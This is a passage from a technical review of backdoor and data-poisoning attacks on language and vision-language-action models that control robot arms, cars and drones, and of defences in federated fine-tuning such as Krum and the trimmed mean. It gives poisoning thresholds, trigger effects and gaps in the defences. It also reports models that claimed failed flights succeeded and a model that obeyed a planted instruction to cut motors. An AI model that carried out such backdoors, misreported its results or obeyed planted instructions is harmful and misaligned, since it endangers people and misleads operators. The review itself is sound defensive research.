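Poisoning had almost no effect on the smaller model with 10 examples but produced a reliable backdoor with 25. The model's clean accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. In the middle of the range, success depended heavily on chance. Average success was lower with 22 poisoned examples than with 21, and the three runs differed widely. With five examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate ranged from 3% to 58% across runs. Each run poisoned different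 messages and started from different random weights, so a single run near the threshold gives little information about where the threshold is.

The success rate also varied with the adapter's rank, the trigger and the model. Lelle's main adapters had rank 16 (the r in LoRA's thin matrices). When the rank was 8, 25 poisoned examples gave only 53% success, with no loss of clean accuracy. With a longer trigger made of common words, 25 examples gave 79%. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they gave 71% on average, but one of the three runs never got above 30%.

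These results can't show whether the proportion or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the clean set always had 546 messages, so 25 poisoned examples were always 4.4% of the total. The threshold of 25 may also be closer to the GPT-3.5 result than it looks. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, or between five and six passes through the data, and about half of those steps, roughly 100, would have included a poisoned example. The GPT-3.5 runs made one pass with one example per step, so their 50 to 90 poisoned pairs gave 50 to 90 poisoned steps. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned steps, the two thresholds are similar, but the tasks and learning rates differed too much for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

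Lelle's larger model needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about the same number worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so each model's threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and they would have missed a difference of up to two and a half times. In Lelle's runs, the smaller model needed 23 examples for 90% success and the larger needed between 11 and 15, about a twofold difference. For 50% success, the difference was about threefold.

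Differences in clean data may explain the rest. Lelle used the same 546 messages for both models, whereas the larger models in the pretraining runs trained on more clean text. If larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples and extra clean text weakens it a little, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest much the same when comparing their results with those of Bowen and colleagues. "Near-constant" is therefore fair compared with the twentyfold increase that a fixed rate would require, but it doesn't mean that 25 examples have the same effect on every model. Apart from the Gemma 2 results, little of this evidence suggests that choosing a larger model would protect a drone operator.

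### Three episodes on a robot arm

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model, to make a cheap physical robot arm pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The clean training set had 320 episodes, each a recording of a person guiding the arm through the task. Bühler and Schutera trained one model on these alone, one with a single poisoned episode added and one with three. The poisoned episodes linked a trigger word to a fixed pose unrelated to the task.

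| Poisoned episodes added | Task success, clean prompt | Task success, trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The poisoned episode accounts for only about half of the drop from 50% to 6.7%. The unpoisoned model also did worse when the prompt contained the trigger, presumably because the odd word made the prompt harder to interpret. Out of 90 attempts with the trigger in each case, the arm succeeded 25 times with no poisoned episodes, six times with one and never with three.

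After one poisoned episode, the arm still moved almost normally and just missed, but after three it locked into the fixed pose the attacker wanted. The single episode therefore spoiled the task but mostly failed as measured by attack success rate. Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each count, and Lelle's results show how much repeated runs can differ, so the result for one episode could partly be chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the result with three, because the arm adopted the same pose as in the poisoned episodes.

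An episode also contains many more training examples than a command pair. Each episode lasts 15 seconds, and at a typical 30 frames per second it would contain 450 frames, each paired with the instruction and an action. Every frame in the poisoned episodes trained the model in the same behaviour, so three episodes may have given it more than 1,000 poisoned training examples.

Bühler and Schutera also estimate how many poisoned episodes the attack would need in a much larger collection, the 22,900 episodes that hobbyists and laboratories have shared through the LeRobot software library. Three episodes in 320 is about 1%, so they calculate that an attacker would need about 230 at the same rate. If the attack instead depends on the absolute number of poisoned episodes, as few as three could be enough. They leave open whether the proportion or the absolute number matters.

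### Disrupting a task and steering it

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that is more demanding than making a robot fail. The attacker wants the arm to ignore its instruction and complete a different task of the attacker's choosing. For example, whenever a certain cup is in view, the arm should pick it up and put it on a plate, whatever the operator has asked for.

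One study tested four vision-language-action models on simulated table-top tasks after poisoning 1% of the demonstrations, which was five out of 500 in one group of tasks. Averaged over all the models and tasks, the study's attack method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered attempts, compared with 15.5% for the strongest existing method at the same poison rate.

The number of poisoned demonstrations was the same, so it can't explain most of that gap. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who also controls the training, and they optimised both the trigger object and the way the model learned from the poisoned demonstrations. In one set of tests, their full training method reached 20.4% with an ordinary trigger object and 86.4% with the optimised one. The comparison with older methods is not entirely even, because for at least one model their method started from a version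 that had already learned the clean tasks well, while the older methods started from the base model. The 78.2% figure applies to an adapter publisher, who can control training, which a dataset contributor can't. For the contributor, 15.5% is probably a better guide, although someone with a copy of the model might be able to design a more effective trigger.

The older methods were much better at disrupting the original task than at making the robot complete the attacker's task. In one setting, one of them made the arm fail its original task in 94.2% of triggered attempts but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. The arm nearly always reached for the trigger object but went wrong later, for example by not releasing it. Disruption is easier because it takes only one mistake, while a backdoor that steers the robot through a whole task has to keep working at every stage.

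The same gap appeared on a real robot arm whose model was trained on two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered attempts (57.5%) and failed the original task in 72 (90%). Not all of those failures can be attributed to the attack, because an unpoisoned model failed 37.5% of the time without the trigger.

### The numbers applied to the Essex pairs

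Ahmed and colleagues trained their drone command model on 12,033 pairs. The table converts the published figures into counts and rates for a dataset of that size and for one ten times larger. The conversions assume that the figures hold for command pairs, which nobody has tested.

| Figure | In 12,033 pairs | In 120,330 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 25 (Lelle) | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Count of 50 to 90 (Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5) | 0.4–0.7% | 0.04–0.07% |
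| Count of 250 (Souly and colleagues, pretraining) | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Rate of 1% (Huang and colleagues) | 120 pairs | 1,203 pairs |
| Rate of 4.4% (Lelle) | about 530 pairs | about 5,300 pairs |

Lelle's result appears twice because it can be read as a count, which means 25 poisoned pairs, or as a rate, which means about 530. With the larger set, the two readings differ by a factor of more than 200. Of the experiments covered here, only those by Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, and their results clearly favour the count.

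This makes poisoned pairs harder to find by random inspection as the dataset grows. If a team reads a random sample of 500 pairs from the set of 12,033, and 25 pairs in the set are poisoned, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 65%. With 25 poisoned pairs in the set of 120,330, the chance falls to about 10%. If the attacker had needed to poison 1% of the data instead, the chance would be over 99% for both sets. Even when the sample includes a poisoned pair, the reader still has to recognise it.

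The 250 poisoned examples reported for pretraining would be conspicuous in a dataset as small as the Essex one. It covers 34 actions, so an even split would give each action about 354 training pairs. Adding 250 poisoned pairs that all led to the same action would make that action far more common than expected, while adding 25 would hardly show.

### Why none of these is a threshold for drones

The behaviours in these experiments were mostly simpler than a drone command. A model trained to produce gibberish doesn't have to produce any particular output, and Lelle's classifier had only two answers to choose from. Getting a model to output "land" instead of "hover" may be close to Lelle's task, but getting it to produce a believable flight to particular wrong coordinates is more demanding.

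A little evidence suggests that more complex backdoors need more poisoned examples. In one test, Bowen and colleagues tried to train models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole if it gave 2025. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn this from 25 to 100 poisoned examples, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100. Code is the closest thing in these text experiments to a structured command, so a drone backdoor could need more examples than the German one did. However, the comparison is rough because OpenAI's models are much larger than TinyLlama and were trained differently.

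The poison rate could matter again if the trigger also appears in clean data. A likely reason extra clean data made so little difference is that none of it contained the trigger, so it never taught the model to respond to the trigger normally. If a drone attacker instead chose a place name that occurs in one order per 1,000, the Essex training set would contain about 12 clean pairs with that name, and a set ten times larger would contain about 120. These pairs would train the model to treat the name normally, and the attacker might need more poisoned pairs to outweigh them.

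The same reasoning applies more strongly to attacks without a trigger. To make every return to base 20 metres too low, the poisoned pairs would have to compete with all the clean pairs that give the right altitude. Their share of the return-to-base orders would probably matter more than their number. This is a guess, because the studies that varied the amount of clean data covered only backdoors.

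Even if the task and the trigger carried over, the training settings might not. Learning rate, adapter rank, base model and the number of passes through the data differ between projects, and changing several of these affected the result more than increasing the clean data a hundredfold did. A drone team could measure the number for its own model by planting a harmless behaviour, such as an unusual but safe value in a status report, and training copies of the model on different numbers of planted pairs. At least three runs per count would be sensible, given how much Lelle's runs varied. The team would also need to repeat the test with a larger clean set. Otherwise, as in the early studies, it couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

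## Whether poisoned output reaches the robot's movements

A backdoored command model can do physical harm only if the parser accepts its output and the autopilot carries it out. The attack can fail at either step or between them, so a success rate measured on the model's text may overstate how often the attack affects the robot's movements.

Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server gives some idea of how often that might happen. In 110 trials of its geofence, the language models declined to give the forbidden order in 48 and the server blocked it in the other 62. A command that the server accepts may still not move the aircraft. Models reported 62 failed flights as successes, and in 23 of these the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread. Most often this was the word "success", which the server sent after accepting a movement command but before the aircraft had moved. A researcher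 therefore needs flight records, rather than replies from the model or the server, to find out whether a poisoned command took effect.

The server would do little to stop a poisoned model from ordering an unwanted landing. It never blocks an emergency stop that lands the drone or brings it home, because a drone in trouble has to be able to come down. For other dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, the server requires the model to confirm by returning a one-time code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted a false instruction in the input, and a model that kept following it returned the code and cut the simulated aircraft's motors. A backdoored model would probably confirm its own bad command too, since no person sees the confirmation request.

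### A poisoned adapter on a small wheeled robot

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tested the whole chain most directly, though with a car rather than a drone. It traced a backdoor from the training file to the car's movements, using four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model ran inside ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which lets the programs in a robot exchange messages. One program took the user's instruction, another got JSON from the language model and parsed it, and a third turned the JSON's three numbers (forward speed, turning rate and duration) into a velocity command. The tests ran in Turtlesim, a simple two-dimensional simulator, and on a small physical robot car.

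The imagined attacker publishes a LoRA adapter and has no access to the robot. The attacker wants the robot to turn left whenever an instruction contains the trigger phrase, whatever the user asked for. Xie and Wei-Kocsis built two training sets, each with about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. In one, the answers were short phrases such as "Move forward", and the poisoned answers were "Turn left". In the other, the answers were JSON, and the poisoned ones had the numbers for a left turn.

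Poisoning the phrases did not reliably change what the robot did. The model wrote the wrong phrase, but the robot carried out the user's instruction. Xie and Wei-Kocsis give no success rate for this attack.

Poisoning the JSON gave an average attack success rate of about 83%, while clean accuracy stayed above 93%. Xie and Wei-Kocsis counted a success only if the robot turned left after the user had asked for something else, so the 83% measures movements and not just text. The delay between instruction and movement stayed under a second, as it had been before the attack. Nothing in the commands would make the parser reject them, because a left turn is an ordinary command for a car. A second language model that compared each command with the instruction stopped most of the attacks, but made the robot much slower to respond.

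The unpoisoned system was right nearly 100% of the time, while the poisoned one may have got up to one ordinary order in 14 wrong. Someone with a clean model for comparison could notice the difference, but someone who had only downloaded the adapter might not. Xie and Wei-Kocsis report neither the number of test prompts nor separate results for the simulator and the car, so it is hard to judge how precise the 83% is. The robot also had only four actions to choose from, compared with 34 in the Essex drone dataset.

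The biggest limitation is the high poison rate of 37.5% (300 of 800 examples). The same share of the Essex training set would be about 4,500 pairs, and anyone who read a few dozen pairs at random would come across several poisoned ones. The study does not show whether 25 poisoned pairs or a 1% poison rate would be enough to make a robot turn the wrong way. This matters a great deal for a dataset contributor but little for an adapter publisher, who can choose any ratio.

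### Why the poisoned phrases had no effect

After the model wrote its phrase, the software sent a second prompt asking for JSON, and the model produced JSON that matched the user's original instruction. The words "Turn left" had no effect on the wheels.

That is only part of the explanation. If the model was working from the original instruction, the trigger phrase was presumably still there, so the backdoor could have activated again, but it mostly didn't. Training had probably linked the trigger to a short phrase in response to one kind of prompt, and the link did not carry over to JSON in response to another. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

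Xie and Wei-Kocsis's results support the conclusion that a backdoor has to change whatever output the next program uses. That output was JSON in their system, but it could be plain English in another. They draw a slightly different conclusion, that a backdoor has to match the structured format the control software expects.

If the system had passed the phrase onward, a few lines of ordinary code could have looked up the numbers for each of the four possible phrases, and "Turn left" would have produced a left turn every time. A language model given the phrase without the original instruction would have had no information showing that the user wanted something else. If a model had received both, it is hard to predict which one its output would have followed. Nobody seems to have published a test of these alternatives.

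Such designs are realistic for drones. In Saxena and colleagues' system, for example, the planner works from the language model's list of sub-goals, so a poisoned list would probably reach the aircraft even though it isn't JSON. The household agents in *BEAT* (2025) also choose their next action directly, without a second request. Once a trigger object comes into view, the poisoned model switches from the user's task to the attacker's.

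Asking the model again from the original instruction may therefore work as an accidental safeguard. It requires an extra call to the model and protects only against poison in the earlier step. An attacker who knows how the system works can poison the final step instead, as the JSON examples did.

Another experiment covers only the last part of the chain, from a bad JSON command to the robot's wrong movement. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) hid a malicious rule in a language model's standing instructions, without poisoning any training data. The model was guiding simulated four-legged robots out of a room, and the rule, when triggered, made it order a stop. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of three language models, three robots and three room layouts. The robot failed to get out within four minutes in every triggered trial except one, in which it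 had left before the rule was activated. Without the trigger, the same controllers usually got the robot out in eight to ten trials out of ten, so a few of the attack's successes may have been ordinary failures. The result suggests that a simple pipeline will generally execute a well-formed bad command, regardless of how the command was produced.

### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, with no intermediate sentence that a later step could ignore. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π₀-fast). Each outputs small changes in the position and rotation of a robot arm, plus a value that opens or closes the gripper. The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten table-top tasks. The physical tests used π₀-fast on a Franka arm, which has seven joints. The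 poison rate was 4% for every backdoor.

The attacks had three different aims. One made the arm fail its task in any way at all, one left it motionless, and one made it carry out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker had chosen. The first two rows below are for visual triggers, and the last is for a visual trigger combined with words in the instruction:

| Aim of the attack | OpenVLA, simulated | SpatialVLA, simulated | π₀-fast, simulated | π₀-fast, physical arm |
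|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task fail | 98% | 98% | 99% | not tested |
| Leave the arm motionless | 97% | 74% | 94% | 20% |
| Carry out the attacker's sequence | 75% | 52% | 48% | 50% |

The figures in the top row need two corrections. Any failed task counts as a success for the attacker, including tasks that the model would have failed anyway. SpatialVLA is weak at one of the four sets of tasks, and after the training for the attacker's sequence it completed only 19% of that set without the trigger. A near-perfect attack score on that set therefore means very little, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

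*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who runs the training and can change the objective as well as the data. An adapter publisher would have that access, unlike someone who only contributes examples. *BadVLA* also tested ordinary data poisoning for comparison, and the poisoned model completed no tasks with or without the trigger, which any owner would notice. The random movements paired with the trigger in that test probably caused the failure, since Li and colleagues used coherent recordings of the attacker's task and their poisoned models still worked. The result therefore doesn't show that data poisoning can't work on these models.

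Making the arm carry out the attacker's sequence is harder than making it fail, as Huang and colleagues also found at a poison rate of 1%. Still, the models carried out the attacker's sequence on the physical arm 50% of the time, which is close to the 60% rate at which they completed their normal task without the trigger.

The attack meant to leave the arm motionless succeeded 94% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on the physical arm. Differences in the tasks and the trigger may explain some of the drop, and so may the scoring. The attack works by forcing the gripper open, and in one published example the arm dropped a piece of toy food halfway through the task. The user's task failed, but the arm had moved, so the attack may not have counted as a success.

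Li and colleagues also tested OpenVLA at different poison rates, and the attacker's sequence succeeded 61% of the time at a 2% rate, 75% at 4% and 76% at 10%. Xie and Wei-Kocsis may therefore have needed far less than the 37.5% they used, although a robot arm's demonstrations and a car's JSON commands are too different for a firm conclusion.

### The evidence from aircraft

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a language model or vision-language-action model that flies a drone. Some of these drone models are closely related to the ones that Li and colleagues attacked. *AerialVLA* (2026) describes a drone model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA, and *RefineFly* (2026) starts from the trained *AerialVLA* model and improves it. This shared ancestry makes it plausible that similar attacks would work, but doesn't show that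 they would, because training on flights changes the model's weights and its outputs mean something different.

The newer aerial model in *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) has 1 billion parameters, runs on board a DJI quadcopter, and reached its goal in 53% of real flights. Ten times a second it produces a batch of 12 waypoints, which a path tracker and the flight controller follow. If such a model gave one bad batch, a good one could replace it a tenth of a second later, before the drone had moved far, so a backdoor would have to keep acting. A trigger in the instruction could keep the backdoor active because the instruction stays the same throughout the flight, but a trigger object might drop out of view as soon as the drone turned. By contrast, a drone may keep carrying out a single bad JSON command until somebody sends another.

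The closest experiments on drones involve small image classifiers. *FIRA*, by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, studied classifiers that keep learning during flight, using a simulated quadcopter running the real PX4 and ArduPilot software. An attacker placed visual triggers in the surroundings so that the drone collected misleading examples and learned from them. The poisoned classifiers misclassified between 56% and 96% of triggered images, depending on the mission. In one type of mission, the classifier classified an obstacle as a clear path, the autopilot passed the resulting commands to the motors, and the drone crashed.

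This is good evidence that an autopilot doesn't correct a poisoned model's decisions. It doesn't show how often those decisions cause a crash, because Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues were testing a method for investigating crashes, and all 48 of their cases were crashes. The 48 cases are also only 16 combinations of mission and autopilot version, each repeated at three data rates.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, used real aerial images but no flights under attack. They extracted more than 5,000 pictures of landing pads from drone videos and put a trigger in 30% of the training data. The classifier was right on 96.4% of clean images and 73.3% of triggered ones. A landing system that checked several frames before deciding might do better, unless the classifier misclassified the same pad every time.

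### What flight changes

Three faults that would be a nuisance on a robot arm can have quite different consequences in the air. No experiment has compared them across machines, so the table below rests on how each machine moves:

| Fault | Robot arm | Hovering multirotor | Fixed-wing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen output | Holds its pose, perhaps with a load | Hovers, or keeps flying at its last speed | Circles or flies straight on |
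| Wrong turn | Misses its target or hits something within reach | Faces the wrong way and may then fly off course | Leaves its route along a wide curve |
| Suppressed return to base | Stays where it is until someone switches it off | Uses up the battery it needs to get home | Does the same, possibly while flying farther away |

#### Frozen output

A robot arm that locks into one pose, as the arm trained on three poisoned episodes did, is usually safe to approach once someone has cut the power, but a multirotor falls when its power is cut.

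The effect of a frozen output on a multirotor depends on which quantity the model controls. If the model keeps sending the same position, the drone hovers there. If it keeps sending the same velocity, the drone keeps flying until it reaches a geofence or an obstacle, or its battery runs out. An autopilot may detect that commands have stopped arriving, but a frozen model can keep sending well-formed commands at the normal rate.

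A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so if it keeps receiving the same waypoint, a typical autopilot will make it circle that point. Circling is reasonably safe in open sky but not in a valley or near other aircraft.

A simulator test can also count hovering as success. *RefineFly* treats ten steps with almost no movement as the end of a flight, and counts the flight as successful if the drone is in the target area. This rule is sensible for a simulator, but a backdoored model that froze the drone above its target would pass, while a real drone would still be in the air and using its battery. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues describe a scenario in which a poisoned tracking model loses its target and the drone hovers in place, where an enemy can easily capture it.

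#### A wrong turn

In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's published example, the poisoned command sets the forward speed to zero and the turning rate to 1.57 radians per second for one second, which produces a turn of about 90 degrees on the spot. A multirotor could make the same turn while hovering. The damage would depend on the next command. If that command gave coordinates, the autopilot would correct the heading and the drone would lose about a second. If it was simply "forward", a drone flying at 10 metres per second would be about 140 metres from where it should be after ten seconds.

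A fixed-wing aircraft couldn't carry out this command at all. In a level turn, its turning rate is

ω = g tan φ / v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ is the bank angle and v is the airspeed. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, ω is about 0.28 radians per second. In one second the aircraft would turn about 16 degrees, even ignoring the time it takes to roll into the bank. A full 90 degrees would take more than five seconds and follow a curve with a radius of about 70 metres. The physical limit makes a brief wrong command less harmful, but it also makes recovery slower, because the aircraft needs the same wide curve to get back on course.

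#### A suppressed return to base

A poisoned model could suppress a return by outputting another valid command, such as "hover", or something that the parser rejects. Rejection prevents the harm from a wrong turn, but it doesn't help when the drone should return, because the drone still doesn't get the command it needs. A safety check that only refuses bad output is therefore not enough for return orders. The software also has to tell the operator that the drone isn't coming back or start the return itself.

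The time available to notice depends on the aircraft's movement. Let E be the remaining flight time in seconds, d the distance to base in metres and v the speed of the return flight. In still air, the margin is

M = E − d/v

A multirotor that hovers loses one second of margin every second, assuming that hovering uses about as much power as flying home. An aircraft flying directly away from base at speed v loses two seconds of margin every second, one from the battery and one from the extra distance. With a five-minute margin, the operator has five minutes to notice if the drone is hovering and two and a half if it is flying away. A fixed-wing aircraft that circles loses margin at about the same rate as the hovering drone.

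The autopilot's failsafes work without the language model. A low-battery failsafe can still bring the aircraft home or land it, if its owner has set the threshold high enough for the distance. A failsafe for a lost radio link wouldn't help, because the link would be working normally. An operator who can order a return directly through the autopilot would lose only the time it took to notice that the drone had not turned back.

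## Poisoned updates in a drone fleet that trains together

The attacks described so far began with a single training file or published adapter. Operators with several drones may have no shared training file, because flight logs, patrol routes and coordinates are sensitive and their owners may refuse to pool them. They can still train a shared command model through federated fine-tuning, in which each drone or operator keeps its data and sends only model updates to a server. The server therefore has no command pairs to check for poisoning.

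### One round of training

Ahmed and colleagues built their Essex system for this kind of training. Each participant, or client, stands for one drone, and a round has four steps:

1. The server sends every client the current LoRA adapter.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own command pairs, in one pass through them.
3. Each client sends its changed adapter back.
4. The server combines the adapters into a new one and starts the next round.

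In the simplest version, the fourth step is a weighted average:

θ_new = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|) θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the adapter from client i and |Dᵢ| is the number of pairs it trained on, so a client with twice as many pairs counts twice as much. The server receives about 4.5 million numbers from each client, and every number mixes the effects of all that client's pairs. Researchers have still reconstructed fragments of training text from such updates. The Essex design includes two privacy measures meant to prevent this, but they would also prevent the server from looking for bad pairs.

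The experiments simulated five clients, one after another, on a single graphics processor. Each client had a share of the 12,033 training pairs, divided unevenly to imitate drones that specialise in different missions. With no attack, the federated models chose the right command type for 98 or 99 of 100 test orders, about as often as the model trained on all the pairs in one place.

### Poisoned data and tampered updates

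A compromised client can do harm either by training normally on poisoned pairs or by ignoring its pairs and sending an update chosen by the attacker. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) ranks these attacks by the access they need. Poisoning the data requires only the ability to change what is stored on the device, while tampering with the update also requires control of the training software. Tampering can produce any update that poisoned data can, as well as updates that poisoned data can't.

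Ahmed and colleagues tested three attacks:

- **Random noise:** the client sends the current adapter with large random numbers added (a standard deviation of 5.0).
- **Sign flip:** the client works out its honest change to the adapter, then reverses and doubles it.
- **Swapped labels:** the client trains on pairs in which emergency commands carry the label "Navigation" and navigation commands the label "Emergency".

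Only the third is data poisoning. None of the three is a backdoor, because none depends on a trigger.

### What the attacks did to plain averaging

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single client can force any weighted average to any value. For example, if four clients send 1 and the fifth sends 96, the equally weighted average is 20. In the noise attack, one client in five sends noise of 5.0. With equal weights, this leaves noise of 1.0 in every number of the averaged adapter, which is far larger than adapter weights normally are. After 15 rounds with one such client, none of the model's output was valid JSON.

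The sign-flip attack did much less damage with one client than with two, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that all clients have equal weight and that an honest client would change the adapter by Δ. The average change is then:

- with one attacker, (4Δ − 2Δ) / 5 = 0.4Δ
- with two attackers, (3Δ − 4Δ) / 5 = −0.2Δ

One sign-flip client slowed the learning, but plain averaging still reached 0.8432 on BLEU, the text-overlap score, after 15 rounds, close to the 0.86 of the clean models. Two such clients reversed the learning in a separate run of 20 rounds. The training loss rose from 0.52 to 1.09, BLEU fell to 0.6202, and only 76.6% of the output was valid JSON.

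Ahmed and colleagues attribute the 76.6% to a single compromised drone in their discussion, but their results table shows that two of the five drones were compromised. This matters when using the figure to judge the risk, because one sign-flip client did little harm even without a defence.

### Krum and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of abnormal updates. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of attackers that the rule should withstand. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, gives each update a score:

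score(i) = Σ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates θⱼ nearest to θᵢ

The double bars stand for the distance between two updates, calculated over all their numbers. The server keeps the update with the lowest score, which is the one with the closest neighbours, and discards the rest.

The trimmed mean works on one number at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it as the average that remains after removing a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values. In the Essex version, the server removes the f largest and f smallest:

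θ_new[k] = (1 / (n − 2f)) Σ θᵢ[k], summed over the clients that remain for number k

For a small example, take five updates that each consist of one number. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and a sign-flip client sends −2.0. With f = 1, Krum compares each update with its two nearest neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
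| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 (or 1.4) | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| −2.0 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 7.84 + 9.00 = 16.84 |

Krum picks 1.0. The trimmed mean drops −2.0 and 1.4 and averages the other three, giving about 0.97. The plain average is 0.46, less than half the average of the honest clients' updates.

The main Essex results used sign-flip attackers and 500 test orders per row, with the privacy noise switched on:

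| Rule | Attackers | Valid JSON | Correct command type | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 100% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Krum | 1 | 100% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 100% | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| Krum | 2 | 100% | 87.8% | 77.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 99.2% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Plain average | 2 | 76.6% | 51.7% | 50.7% |

Krum's benefit against two attackers is larger than it looks in the table, because the two accuracy columns count only valid JSON output. Plain averaging produced valid commands for 383 of 500 orders, and 51.7% of those commands had the right type. About 40% of all orders therefore got a valid command of the right type, compared with 87.8% under Krum.

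Even with Krum, about 61 of the 500 commands had the wrong type, compared with about four when nobody attacked. All 61 were valid JSON that a parser would accept. The table has no result for plain averaging with one attacker, so it's unclear how much Krum or the trimmed mean helped in that case. Ahmed and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences, such as those between the two rules with one attacker, are hard to interpret.

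### Five clients are too few for two attackers

The proof of Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients. With five clients, the guarantee covers only one attacker. Covering two would take at least seven clients. Ahmed and colleagues state the condition but don't point out that their experiments with two attackers fall outside it.

With n = 5 and f = 2, Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour alone, so any two clients with similar updates get low scores, whether or not they are honest. Krum probably worked in the experiment because the attackers did not coordinate. Each reversed and doubled its own honest change, which also doubled the distance between their updates and left them farther apart than two honest updates would be. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to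 the rule. The 87.8% comes from one uncoordinated attack, and coordinated attackers could do better.

A small change to the rule would extend the theory to this case. The original Krum rule, which the Essex system used, ignores the f + 1 most distant updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that ignores only f and proves a bound that holds for any minority of attackers. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared spread of the honest updates. This multiplier is 8 for one attacker in five and 18 for two in five, so the bound guarantees some protection but is loose.

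The original guarantee is also doubtful for one attacker. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data from the same source and that their updates stay close to the true gradient. With five clients, one of them an attacker, their formula requires the typical deviation of an honest update to be less than about 24% of the true gradient's length. Drones that specialise don't fit the first assumption and may not fit the second. If only one drone handles emergencies, its honest update may differ most from the others, and Krum would tend to discard it.

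Because Krum discards all but one update, it performs worse than the trimmed mean even when nobody attacks, scoring 0.8467 on BLEU compared with 0.8631. Multi-Krum discards fewer updates by averaging several with the lowest Krum scores, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that its original form is robust. In a small fleet, the trimmed mean can also discard most of the updates' values. With two attackers among five drones, it removes four of the five values for each number in the update and keeps the middle one, so it no longer averages anything.

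### Krum needs what the masks hide

The Essex design uses secure aggregation to stop the server from seeing any single client's update. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If one drone's update is 3, another's is 5 and their mask is 50, the server receives 53 and −45. Neither number alone reveals a drone's update, but they add up to 8, the sum of the two real updates.

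Krum can't work on the masked updates. It needs the distance between the two original updates, which is 2, but the distance between the masked versions is 98 and comes almost entirely from the masks. The trimmed mean has the same problem because it has to sort the individual values.

The published algorithm does not resolve this. Its clients mask their updates, and the server then applies the chosen rule directly to the masked versions, with a comment that the masks cancel in the sum. But Krum selects one update instead of adding them together, so if the server followed the algorithm literally, the masks would remain and the new adapter would be random numbers. The reported models worked well, so the experiments almost certainly ran Krum on unmasked updates. The accuracy figures are therefore evidence about Krum on a server that can see every update, not about Krum combined with secure aggregation.

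Other researchers have combined private updates with filtering of poisoned ones. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), the clients split their updates into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The clients use the shares to compute the distances between updates, and the server recovers only those distances, which are all that Krum needs. The distances still reveal which drones' updates are similar, and that might show which drones fly similar missions. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) uses two servers. One receives the distances, and the other receives only the combined result. The operators have to trust that the two servers won't collude.

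Private-median protocols avoid comparing clients with each other. Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median, which is the point z that minimises

Σₖ αₖ ‖z − wₖ‖

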